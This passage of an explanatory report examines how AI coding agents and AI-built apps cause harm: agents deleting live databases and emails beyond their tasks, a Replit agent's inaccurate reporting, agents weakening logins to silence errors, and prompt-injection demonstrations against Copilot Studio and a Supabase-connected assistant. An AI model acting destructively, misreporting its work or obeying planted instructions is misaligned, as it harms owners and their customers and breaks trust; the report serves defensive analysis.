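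The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the database. However, those limits mostly determine where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit which actions it permits, so that a token for managing web addresses could never delete storage.

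Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the delay now applied to both. PocketOS had also given the agent standing instructions not to run destructive commands unasked. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Crane runs a software company and had configured the project's rules, so this case is not evidence about a typical maker.

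*Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) is the 2026 case closest to the hairdresser's situation. On July 28, a self-described "vibe coder" lost the database of a personal website after connecting Claude Opus 5 to it and letting the agent run commands on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma empties and rebuilds a disposable database for this comparison, but the agent gave it the address of the live one.

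Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those with users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that did not include them. The builder recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the destruction promptly and accurately. This account is based on the builder's own Reddit post.

An approval prompt might not have helped here, because the command looked like a comparison and only the address beside it showed that live data was at risk. *Critical Bug Report*, a second user's account, describes a similar loss with Google's coding tool Antigravity. The user wanted to fix an administrator's login in a test version of an app with a few clients. According to the AI system's later explanation, it had tried to reset the password and had deleted all the tables. The user doesn't mention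 any programming background.

Prisma argues that warnings written for people work poorly on agents. When its older tool refused to continue without a human, the error message named the option that would skip the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task would use it. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the production database and the tool did not check for this. Prisma doesn't identify the builder.

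In most of these prominent cases the owner recovered nearly everything, which may give too hopeful a picture. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging files on people's computers. Among the reports that made clear whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial).

### Assistants made from ready-made parts

OpenClaw is an assistant that people install themselves and connect to services such as their email. One user asked it to go through an inbox and only suggest which messages to delete, but it deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues include this case among incidents with real harm.

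This failure had a different cause from the broken freeze at Replit. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. This inbox was long, and the summary left out the instruction to ask first. The assistant had permission to delete messages throughout, although it needed only read access to suggest deletions. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction. Wang and colleagues do not classify incidents by the owner's programming skill, so the case does not show how non-programmers fare with OpenClaw.

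Nobody attacked that assistant, but *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes what an attacker could do with one built from similar parts. Tenable used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a travel-booking agent without writing code. The agent could create, look up and change bookings in a file of invented customers and card numbers. Tenable gave it restrictive written instructions.

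The agent at first refused to list its tools, but it complied when a researcher sent a chat message that imitated the form of the agent's own instructions. The researchers then obtained other customers' card details and changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This was a demonstration with no real customers. Security specialists built the agent, although Copilot Studio is meant for employees who cannot program.

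Tenable attributes the leaked card details and the price change to prompt injection, but the agent disclosed the card details after an ordinary request. The researchers had chosen a function that fetches one booking at a time, expecting each customer to see only one, but the agent called it several times. Nothing checked whether a booking belonged to the person asking, which is the same gap in access control that an always-true database rule leaves. The price change had a similar cause, because permission to edit a booking's dates also covered its price. Better instructions might have made the agent harder to manipulate, but limiting its lookups and the fields it could edit would have protected the data even if someone had manipulated it.

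### Instructions in a support ticket

In Tenable's test the attacker talked to the agent directly, but an attacker can also leave instructions where an agent will later read them while working for someone else. General Analysis, a security firm, demonstrated this in July 2025 with Cursor connected to a Supabase database through an MCP server.

Willison (2025) summarizes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer makes a routine request for the assistant to show the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker posing as a customer, contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services and copies the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

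The database's row-level security did not help, because the assistant connected with a credential that bypasses it. General Analysis reported a demonstration, not an actual theft, and the user in its scenario is a developer. A maker who connected an assistant the same way would run the same risk, and would probably be less likely to notice a strange entry in a table.

This scenario combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, which Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls a "lethal trifecta". Supabase already recommended connecting assistants in read-only mode and to one project at a time. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison still considers a read-only connection very risky, since an assistant may have other ways to send out what it reads.

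### How much harm comes from attacks

Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents since January 2025 in which an agent's own action caused real-world harm. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injection. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that accidents cause the damage and that prompt injection remains a laboratory problem.

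The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues has 78 records in which a generative AI agent acted and real harm followed, 44 from attacks or attempts in the wild and 34 from failures without an attacker. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 of its 344 cases (55%) as having no outside attacker. The catalogues cover different periods and use different criteria. Wang and colleagues, for example, put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Many attacks use malicious software packages instead of planted instructions.

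These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. They may also omit successful prompt injections, because an assistant that copies a customer list leaves the records in place and the owner might not notice.

Some accident reports contain errors. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they checked, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause.

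The well-known Replit case can also give the wrong impression of how often agents cause harm by breaking explicit rules. Wang and colleagues attribute only 7 of the 72 real-world harms to this. More obedient models would not by themselves prevent the 23 harms in which the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, or the 21 in which it could take a serious action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require.

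### Permissions beyond the task

In both the accidents and the demonstrations, the agent could do something that its task did not require.

| Case | Evidence | Builder | Task | Unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Harm done, data restored | Investor without a developer; coding skill unclear | Build an app during a freeze | Change production data |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Harm done, data restored | Engineer | Remove duplicate cloud resources | Destroy the live platform |
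| PocketOS, 2026 | Harm done, data restored | Founder of a software company | Work on a test copy | Delete production storage |
| Personal website, 2026 | Harm done, mostly restored | Self-described vibe coder | Repair pages and database structure | Reset the live database |
| Antigravity user's app | Harm done, by the user's account | Unknown | Repair one login | Delete every table |
| OpenClaw inbox | Harm done | Unknown | Suggest deletions | Delete emails |
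| Copilot Studio travel agent, 2025 | Researcher's demonstration | Security researchers | Manage a customer's booking | Read others' bookings and set prices |
| Supabase assistant, 2025 | Researcher's demonstration | Security researchers | List support tickets | Read secret tokens and write to the database |

Such permissions can go unnoticed for a long time because they usually do no damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three professional developers who had switched off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their agents could also reach production databases, where two of them each deleted a temporary table that the developer had meant to rebuild. The company lost nothing and recorded no security incident. This was still an exposure, because no control would have stopped the agents if the tables had held customer records.

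Some of the builders could have removed the excess permission more easily than others. Grigorev could have kept his two projects apart, as the agent advised. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but Railway's screens did not make the difference clear. Lemkin had no such choice, because Replit gave his app one database for both testing and live use. The self-described vibe coder could have connected a test copy, but only after learning that the agent might confuse the two.

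Narrower permissions would probably have prevented all the deletions in the table, because none of the tasks required deleting live data. Narrower permissions protect less completely against prompt injection. The hairdresser's email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look up bookings and send replies, which together make up Willison's trifecta. The hairdresser could limit each reply to the bookings of the customer who wrote, but the assistant could not do its job without all three elements.

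## Scans of published apps across the web

Security firms have searched thousands of published apps for open tables, leaked keys and pages without a login, which a visitor to an app can discover. These scans can't detect failures that leave no trace for visitors, such as an agent deleting a database. Because a scan applies the same test to every app in a sample, it can produce a failure rate, which case reports cannot. The rate depends heavily on the total number of apps used as the denominator. One finding about Lovable apps from November 2026 gives a rate of 30%, 21% or under 5% for the same count of sites, depending on the total used.

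### Lovable apps in a web archive

Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm that worked with Handelsblatt, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It then examined the 34,545 that keep their data in Supabase. According to KIberblick, 24,664 of those sent database records to the browser on the first visit, before anyone had logged in. On 7,403 sites, the records included email addresses, spread over 10,560 tables.

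| Denominator | Number | Share with email addresses (7,403) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that sent records without a login | 24,664 | 30% |
| Projects that use Supabase | 34,545 | 21% |
| All Lovable projects found | 159,041 | 4.7% |

The 21% figure is the most useful for someone whose Lovable app has a Supabase database, because it covers every app that Crissy Field examined. The 30% leaves out apps that sent nothing on the first visit. The 4.7% includes 124,496 projects that the firm did not examine, as if they had passed. Supabase is the backend that Lovable connects most often, so many of those projects probably store no data, but others may use a different database.

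None of these percentages measures the share of apps that leak private data. Crissy Field cautions that 30% is not a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses are public contact addresses or test data. For example, the hairdresser's app would count among the 7,403 if she stored her salon's public contact address in the database.

The figure of 24,664 is even weaker evidence of leaks. Many sites have good reason to send strangers some records, such as prices, but MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) describes all these sites as having open databases. The other 9,881 Supabase apps are not known to be safe either, because an app that opens with a login form may send no records at first, even if the rules on its tables are weak.

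Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, gives a narrower count of about 4,000 apps that leaked sensitive data. That is about 12% of the 34,545 apps that use Supabase. Some accounts give the share as 15.9%, but that percentage fits the 24,664 sites that sent records, since 15.9% of those is about 3,900.

This count is less well supported than the others because KIberblick's more detailed account leaves it out. Ganglani also writes that the apps leaked passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages, but this describes the worst finds rather than a typical app. KIberblick mentions passport numbers in just over 1,000 records, so most of the 4,000 apps could not have held even one.

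The best evidence of real faults comes from further read-only requests that the researchers sent with the same public key, for data that the pages had not loaded by themselves. Besides the passport numbers, the exposed data included 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers, contracts, invoices, payment details and photos. Hardly any owner would publish such things on purpose. The researchers did not download the databases in full and counted only what they had retrieved, so the exposure may be larger.

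Crissy Field does not publish which access-control mistakes recur, because it does not want to give attackers instructions. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the published counts don't separate sites with no access rules from sites whose rules always evaluate to true. An automatic check is more likely to miss the second kind.

The sample is large but not representative of Lovable apps, as Crissy Field acknowledges. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the number of Lovable projects at more than 70 million by September 2026, so the archive contained about 0.2% of them. If only 11% of projects were live, as in Deng and colleagues' open-source sample, the archive would have contained roughly 2% of the live apps. Web crawlers find pages mostly by following links, so they are likely to miss a small tool whose address only a few colleagues know.

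Handelsblatt received the first tips in August and presented them to Lovable, which called the matter an industry-wide problem. The newspaper also reported that data thieves could have exploited the gap for at least a year, which does not mean that anyone is known to have done so.

### Supabase databases beyond Lovable

A scan that went beyond Lovable's apps gives some support to the company's description of the problem as industry-wide. The security company UpGuard published *Everything Everywhere* on September 23, 2026. Its researchers compiled a list of about 300,000 websites that showed signs of using Supabase, regardless of the tool used to build them. According to Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises a competing scanner, the list came from BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technologies that websites use, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's data on how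 sites perform for Chrome users.

For each site, the researchers took the public key from the browser code and asked the database for a table called "users". When no such table existed, the database sometimes revealed another table that they could read. They found 16,326 databases with readable tables, of which 9,104 appeared to hold personal data.

The number of readable databases is about 5% of the number of sites, and the number that appeared to hold personal data is about 3%. These rates are approximate because UpGuard's total is a round number and two sites can share a database. The often-repeated "more than half" is correct, but it refers to the 56% of readable databases that appeared to hold personal data, not to half of all sites using Supabase.

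Asking for "users" makes the test narrow, but finding that table open is fairly good evidence of a mistake. A table of users is rarely meant for everyone, as a table of prices usually is, although a social network might publish its members' usernames. The test can miss other open tables. The hairdresser's app would pass if its open table were called "bookings" and the database didn't reveal that name.

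Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, writes that the researchers could read the contents of all 16,326 databases, but Antipov explains that they mostly studied table structures and field names. A field called "phone" suggests personal data, but it may be empty or full of invented numbers. Smaller groups of databases had fields that suggested passwords or login tokens, and a few had fields resembling bank card details.

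UpGuard examined several databases more closely to see whether the data was real. One, from a service for creators of adult content, held more than 100,000 private messages and records on 65,467 users, including birth dates, details from identity documents and payment details. A parking service exposed the license plates, visit histories and staff notes of more than 100,000 customers. A service for people moving to Canada stored 884 passwords as plain text in its database. The field names therefore sometimes correspond to serious exposures, but UpGuard did not draw a random sample from which to estimate how often.

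Another database belonged to a service that receives one-time login codes by text message. It held more than 100,000 messages, including ordinary conversations between people who had nothing to do with the service. An open table can therefore harm people who never used the app. UpGuard notified the owners when it confirmed a substantial exposure.

It is unclear how many of the 16,326 databases belong to AI-built apps. According to Loupia, the researchers blame apps designed by AI coding agents, while Antipov describes such apps as one part of the problem. The sample cannot settle this because the researchers selected sites that use Supabase, which professional developers also use. The result shows that open Supabase tables are common, but not whether non-programmers produce more of them than programmers do.

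### Apps that anyone can open

Some apps display private data to every visitor, so a stranger can see it without querying a database. RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, found such apps while investigating "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and the web host Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data.

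Other accounts define the 5,000 figure differently. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes a WIRED report that more than 5,000 apps had virtually no security and around 40% exposed sensitive data. In The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), roughly 5,000 assets "looked corporate" and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* puts the number with sensitive data close to 2,000.

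The figures are most consistent with about 2,000 apps exposing sensitive data, which is 40% of 5,000. Axios seems to have applied the word "sensitive" to all 5,000. About 2,000 apps are 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, so applying the 40% to all 380,000 would overstate the finding about eighty times.

The 0.5% probably underestimates the share of apps that expose private data. If RedAccess looked closely only at assets that appeared to belong to companies, as The Hacker News's version implies, it did not rule out exposed data in the other 375,000. A hairdresser's app would probably be in that larger group. The denominator is also too large because "assets" includes more than apps. RedAccess separately found phishing sites made with Lovable that imitated companies such as FedEx and Bank of America, but those sites were deliberately public.

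According to Slashdot, some of the exposed apps did have a login page but let in anyone who signed up with an email address. An owner who sees that page has little reason to suspect that the app is open to anyone.

Axios opened several of the apps itself and found a health company's internal list of active clinical trials in the UK, a Brazilian bank's financial information and a cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. RedAccess described others, including one that contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. A milder example was one person's plan for a couple's vacation in Belgium, with hotel and dinner reservations. The number of "sensitive" apps depends on whether the researchers count milder cases like this one.

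Replit and Base44 replied that users choose whether their apps are public. Replit's Amjad Masad wrote that "Public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that a single click changes the setting. A Base44 spokesperson argued that a public app is no more a breach than a public web page is, and told Axios that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Netlify did not respond.

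They also objected to how RedAccess had reported its findings. Lovable and Base44 said that the firm had given them no web addresses, so they could not investigate. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* reports Masad's complaint that Replit had less than 24 hours before the story went to the press. These objections also bear on the evidence, because a platform with the addresses could have asked each owner whether the app was meant to be public.

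The platforms are right that not every public app is a leak. Their reply is weaker for the apps with patients' conversations, which hardly anyone would choose to publish. Some of the apps Axios had viewed went offline within days of the companies being notified, which suggests that somebody had not wanted them to be public. RedAccess also said that some tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and users who don't know about the setting haven't chosen to make their apps public.

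Dor Zvi, the chief executive of RedAccess, told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security." He added that his mother builds apps with Lovable and would not think about role-based access.

The argument about user choice applies more to RedAccess's findings than to those of Crissy Field and UpGuard, because someone who publishes an app agrees to let strangers open its pages but not to let them read its database tables.

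### Counts of flaws and counts of apps

The security-testing company Escape published an earlier scan in October 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the company worked out a technical fingerprint of Lovable apps and searched for it on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected computers. Escape added links from two Reddit communities where people discuss Lovable and Base44. It then removed duplicates, dead addresses and pages that only advertised something.

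This filtering affects the rate because a page that only advertises a product has no bookings or messages to leak, so removing such pages leaves a smaller denominator with a higher share of working apps. Crissy Field's 159,041 projects may include many simple pages, which could partly explain why its lowest percentage is so low. The links from Reddit could have raised or lowered Escape's result, because people post there both to show off finished work and to ask for help with broken apps.

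The initial sample included more than 4,000 apps from Lovable but only about 449 from Create.xyz and 159 from Base44, so the scan provides little evidence about differences between platforms. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site about unapproved AI use at work, the full scan covered 5,600 apps and found more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data.

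One app can have several vulnerabilities, so finding 2,000 of them in 5,600 apps does not mean that 36% of the apps were vulnerable. The 175 cases of exposed personal data allow a somewhat better estimate. They represent about 3% of the apps if each case was in a different app, and less if some apps had several.

*We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) describes a June 2026 scan by the security company Symbiotic Security. The company started with 65,643 web addresses, narrowed them to 1,085 sites that used Supabase, and scanned 1,072 of those. It found at least one flaw in 98% of the apps it scanned, but only 173 apps (16%) had a critical flaw. More than half of the 6,185 findings were low severity or informational.

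Both percentages are correct, but a maker would draw very different conclusions from them. Scanners often list minor issues next to serious ones. Abbi Labs, for example, sells a scanner that checks for both publicly readable tables and security certificates that will soon expire. An expiring certificate needs attention but doesn't expose anyone's bookings.

### Why the rates differ

The scans give rates between 0.5% and 21% even when one picks the result from each that comes closest to a serious exposure.

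| Scan | Sample | What the researchers counted | Count | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Sites sending email addresses without a login | 7,403 | 21% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | Readable databases with signs of personal data | 9,104 | 3% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | Apps with a critical flaw | 173 | 16% |
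| RedAccess, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets from four companies | Apps showing sensitive data to visitors | About 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Escape, October 2025 | About 5,600 AI-built apps | Cases of exposed personal data | 175 | 3% at most |

Crissy Field's 21% for Lovable apps and UpGuard's 3% for Supabase sites in general are not directly comparable, because the two firms measured different things. Crissy Field counted any email address in the records a site sent, including addresses that were meant to be public, so its figure includes false alarms. UpGuard mainly looked for one table name, so it missed some open databases. Part of the gap could still be real, because UpGuard's sample probably includes more sites by professional developers, but it is not possible to tell how much from the published figures.

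The samples also come from different parts of the web. A catalogue of website technologies, a web archive and a Reddit forum are all more likely to include apps that somebody has already noticed. They are less likely to include unfinished experiments or internal tools with real customer records. Missing the experiments would make the measured rates too high if experiments are mostly empty, and missing the internal tools would make them too low.

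Results can differ widely even for the same database service. According to KIberblick, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites in May 2026 and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open. That is about nine times the rate of readable databases that UpGuard found. Differences in the samples and in what counts as "open" probably explain much of the gap.

Palmer and Low's 2025 test came closer to measuring unintended exposure than most of these counts do, because they looked for data that the page had not requested. Researchers could also improve the estimates by drawing a few hundred of Crissy Field's 7,403 sites at random and having people judge whether the addresses belong to private users. That would take much less work than another scan of 100,000 apps and would give a better idea of how many leak.

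Commercial interests also affect how the results reach the public. Crissy Field sells security reviews, and UpGuard, RedAccess, Escape and Symbiotic Security sell security products, so a large number is good advertising for all of them. Readers therefore have reason to check the denominator, especially when a headline cites the 98% without the 16%.

The counts are more reliable than the rates. Even if a large part of UpGuard's 9,104 databases held test data, thousands of others would remain. But the counts cannot be added, because an app made with Lovable that uses Supabase could appear in every scan in the table.

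### What a visitor cannot see

All these researchers had roughly the access of an ordinary visitor. RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe*, a page from a company that sells database checks, is unusually specific about the limits of this access. Only two of RowShield's nine checks work without access to the owner's project. They look for a secret key in the browser code and for tables that anyone can read with the public key. Without project access, RowShield cannot read the database rules, so it cannot tell whether a rule always evaluates to true or whether strangers can change data.

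Suppose the hairdresser's bookings table has an always-true rule that applies only to logged-in users. A scanner that doesn't log in receives no bookings, so the app passes, even though any stranger who registers can read them all. To find this mistake, researchers would have to create accounts on thousands of other people's apps and compare what each account could read. Many owners would object, and in some countries it might be illegal.

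Testing whether outsiders can change data is harder still, because the surest test is to change some of it. Wiz altered a post on Moltbook to show that outsiders could, but doing the same across 300,000 sites could damage real businesses. Crissy Field sent only read requests, and so do the scanners from RowShield and Abbi Labs. Their results therefore leave out failures such as the false payment record that Palmer was able to add to a Lovable site. The scans also can't detect what an AI assistant is permitted to do, because those permissions don't affect the public pages.

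A scan also cannot show why an existing guardrail failed. Lovable automatically checks apps at publishing for problems such as missing access rules, yet Crissy Field found exposed apps in an archive that runs to September 2026. Some owners may have seen a warning and published anyway, and blocking publication would help with those cases. In other apps, the check may have passed a rule that was too broad, and a better check would help. Some apps may also predate the check, and a fresh scan would help find them. Lovable could find out how common each cause is by comparing the exposed apps with its records of warnings and publication dates.

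## Audits of the source code of published apps

A security firm examining an app from outside cannot read its server code, so it can easily miss a function that never checks who is calling it. Someone with the source code can look for the missing check directly. Deng and colleagues examined the code of 200 live apps that AI systems had written almost entirely, and confirmed at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of them (91%). They also used each project's GitHub history of commits, or saved rounds of changes, to try to work out how each flaw had arisen.

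### From 11,150 alerts to 1,186 flaws

The researchers drew the 200 apps at random from the 984 live web apps among the 9,041 projects they collected. They recognized AI-written code by the signatures that tools such as Claude Code leave in commits. After inspecting projects, they set the minimum AI share at 90%, because below that level people had written substantial parts of the app. A stricter limit would have excluded projects in which a person had only edited the description or updated a software package. The median project has 8,254 lines of code, and the median interval between first and last commit is 8.4 days, which leaves little time for a careful security review.

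Two coding agents audited all 200 apps: GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent went through every app twice, once with security instructions from OpenAI and once with a popular open-source set. The audits produced 11,150 raw reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. The researchers merged the duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI system had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.

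Another AI agent then checked whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code, and tried to confirm the flaw with a harmless probe of the live app. This left 1,287 candidates. Two authors independently reviewed each one in the code and on the live site, and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

The two checks removed 44% of the candidates, so publishing the merged AI findings unchecked would have greatly overstated the problem. The AI agent made 838 of the 939 rejections. If it dismissed some real flaws, the true number is higher.

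To look for flaws that all four audits had missed, the researchers had two outside security specialists review 20 projects without seeing the audit results. The specialists found none. Because the sample was small, the researchers claim only that the miss rate is probably below 15%. Their method also detected 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app. That test may be easier than a real app because the AI models were probably trained on text about Juice Shop, though some of its flaws became public only after the models' training ended.

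### How serious the flaws were

Deng and colleagues rated 18.5% of the flaws Critical and 47.3% High (65.8% together), but they don't report what share of apps had a Critical or High flaw. The 91% of apps with at least one flaw includes any whose only flaw was minor, so it is not the share that could lose their customers' data. Apps with only one minor flaw were probably uncommon, though, since the median flawed app had six flaws.

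Access-control failures were the largest group. The researchers found 339 in 64% of the apps and rated 79% of the failures Critical or High. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way. Injection flaws affected 54% of the apps. In an injection attack, the app passes a visitor's text to the database or another visitor's browser, which treats it as a command. Authentication failures, such as a login that doesn't verify the password, affected 51.5% of the apps.

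The 64% rate is far higher than the 0.5% to 21% found by outside scans, partly because 77% of the access-control failures were in server code, which an outside scanner cannot read. The audits also counted any way to read or change something without permission, while most of the scans counted only exposed data.

| Size of app | Apps | Flaws per app | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 lines | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
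| 5,000 to 8,000 lines | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 lines | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 lines | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

Larger apps had more flaws, but fewer per line of code. For someone like the hairdresser, the total per app matters more, because an intruder needs only one way in. Even the smallest apps averaged about two flaws, so keeping an app simple helps but doesn't make it safe.

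The reason the density falls is less clear. Large apps may contain a lot of code that only draws pages and offers few chances for a serious mistake. The AI auditors may also have missed more flaws in long programs, and the outside review of 20 projects was too small to rule this out.

### Eight ways a flaw gets in

To find out how the flaws arose, two authors read the faulty code, the commits that had produced it and any comments beside it. They described each case in their own words, then agreed on eight "failure modes" in three classes. Memory defects occur when a security requirement from earlier in the project gets lost, objective defects when making the app work takes priority over protecting it, and knowledge defects when the agent or the user doesn't recognize what security requires.

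| Class | Failure mode | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | The agent added a key check to new server functions but left 11 older ones open. |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | A note said to add the password check later, and the app went live without it. |
| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | The app kept access tokens in the browser, disguised by an encoding that anyone can reverse. |
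| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 8.4% | The agent got around a login error by adding a login that bypassed the normal check. |
| Knowledge (63.4%) | Hidden security rules | 55.5% | The app inserted text from an outside source into a page without making it harmless first. |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 6.1% | The agent exported database backups and left it to the user to keep them out of the public code. |
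| Knowledge | Hallucination | 1.1% | The code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the app carried on without encryption. |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 0.8% | The project's own guide told the agent to put a secret key in the code under a simple cipher. |

The rarer modes were often more dangerous. Deng and colleagues rated 90% of the flaws from forgotten obligations Critical or High, against 58% of those from hidden security rules. But flaws from hidden rules are so common that they still make up about half of all severe flaws.

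### Rules that nobody stated

A hidden security rule is a requirement that an app must meet to be safe but that the user's request doesn't mention. Professional programmers know many of these rules. They scramble passwords before storing them, check what visitors type before using it, and check permissions on the server. A hairdresser creating a booking app might ask for customers to be able to cancel their bookings. She doesn't add that the server must check whether the booking belongs to the person cancelling it, because she doesn't know she has to. The app works without the check, so she never finds out that it is missing.

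An AI system can repeat the same omission throughout an app. If it leaves out the check for who owns a booking when it writes the cancel function, it may also leave it out of the functions for moving a booking or adding a note. Deng and colleagues found that hidden rules led most often to access-control failures and injection, where the same protection is needed in many places.

They recommend that the companies behind coding agents turn recurring requirements into a list of rules that the harness checks at every stage of the work. This should work well for a rule that is the same in every app, such as scrambling passwords, but it is harder for access control. A harness could check that the cancel function tests the caller's permission, but it would also need to be told who should have permission, which varies by app. In a salon's app, only the customer and the staff should be able to cancel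 a booking, while a sports club might allow members to manage each other's bookings.

The 55.5% figure is less certain than the flaws themselves, because the researchers worked from code, commits and comments and generally couldn't see what users had typed. They acknowledge that they could identify insecure instructions only when a trace survived in the project, which is one reason that category contains only nine flaws. Some of the 658 flaws they attribute to hidden rules may have come from users asking for shortcuts in chats that nobody saved. But unusual requests are unlikely to explain most of them, because a short, ordinary prompt was often enough to reproduce the same flaws in the paper's later replay experiment.

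### Fixes that remove a protection

In 100 cases (8.4%), someone wanted to remove an error, and the AI system did so by weakening the protection that had caused it. In one app, logging in through Supabase produced an error, so the agent added a second login with fixed credentials written into the code. The app worked again, but anyone who found the credentials could get in.

Adding an always-true rule to fill Ana's empty bookings page would be the same kind of repair. The researchers rated 77% of the flaws in this group Critical or High, and most of them were access-control failures.

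A protection lost during a repair should be easier to catch automatically than one that never existed, because a harness could compare the code before and after the repair and stop when a login check or a database rule becomes weaker. It would still need a way to distinguish legitimate changes, since sometimes a protection is too strict.

Software can also look for signs of forgotten tasks. In the app that accepted logins without a password check, a comment in the code marked the check as still to be added. An automated search before publishing would find many such comments. A professional team would probably have caught this one in a review, but a maker who never opens the code won't see it.

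### Whose apps these were

The source code of all 200 apps was public on GitHub. The 72 flaws from user-dependent security include backups and settings files that people had uploaded to these public projects, which would do less harm in private ones. But a missing check in a server function is just as dangerous when the code is private, although an attacker may take longer to find it.

The builders' programming skill is unknown, but Deng and colleagues compared projects that had traces of Lovable to projects that had traces of Claude Code. The two groups had similarly high rates of flawed apps, and the causes ranked in a similar order. Lovable's users are probably less technical on average, so the similarity is some evidence that the results also apply to non-programmers. The evidence is indirect because experienced programmers use Lovable too, and some projects showed signs of several tools.

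Another possible weakness is that Claude Code audited apps it had written. A model that omits a rule when building an app may also miss its absence when auditing one. The second auditor, which used another company's model, and the outside review both reduce this risk. The authors' review reduces it less, because it covered only flaws that an AI auditor had already reported.

### The missing comparison group

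Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written apps, so the 91% doesn't show that AI-written apps are worse. They cite industry figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of web security risks. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of apps had access-control failures, about a seventeenth of the 64% that Deng and colleagues found. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the apps and detection methods were very different. Four AI audits of every app, followed by probes of the live site, may find flaws that a routine test would miss.

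Running the same four audits on 200 live, human-written apps of similar size and age could fill this gap. The AI part of the original study took about 128 hours of computing, so most of the effort would be people reviewing the findings.

Other researchers have compared AI and human code in single commits rather than whole apps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents in their own projects, reports how many new security flaws the automatic scanner Semgrep counted per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.47 for vibe-coded commits, 0.12 for commits by people alone, and 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together. The last two figures are close, which suggests that the person's involvement matters more than whether an AI system wrote some of the lines. But people may also stay more involved when the task is important, which could explain part of the difference.

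The 0.47 is close to the 0.41 that Deng and colleagues found, but neither number is evidence for the other, because Semgrep's alerts are unconfirmed, while Deng and colleagues counted only flaws that had passed their review.

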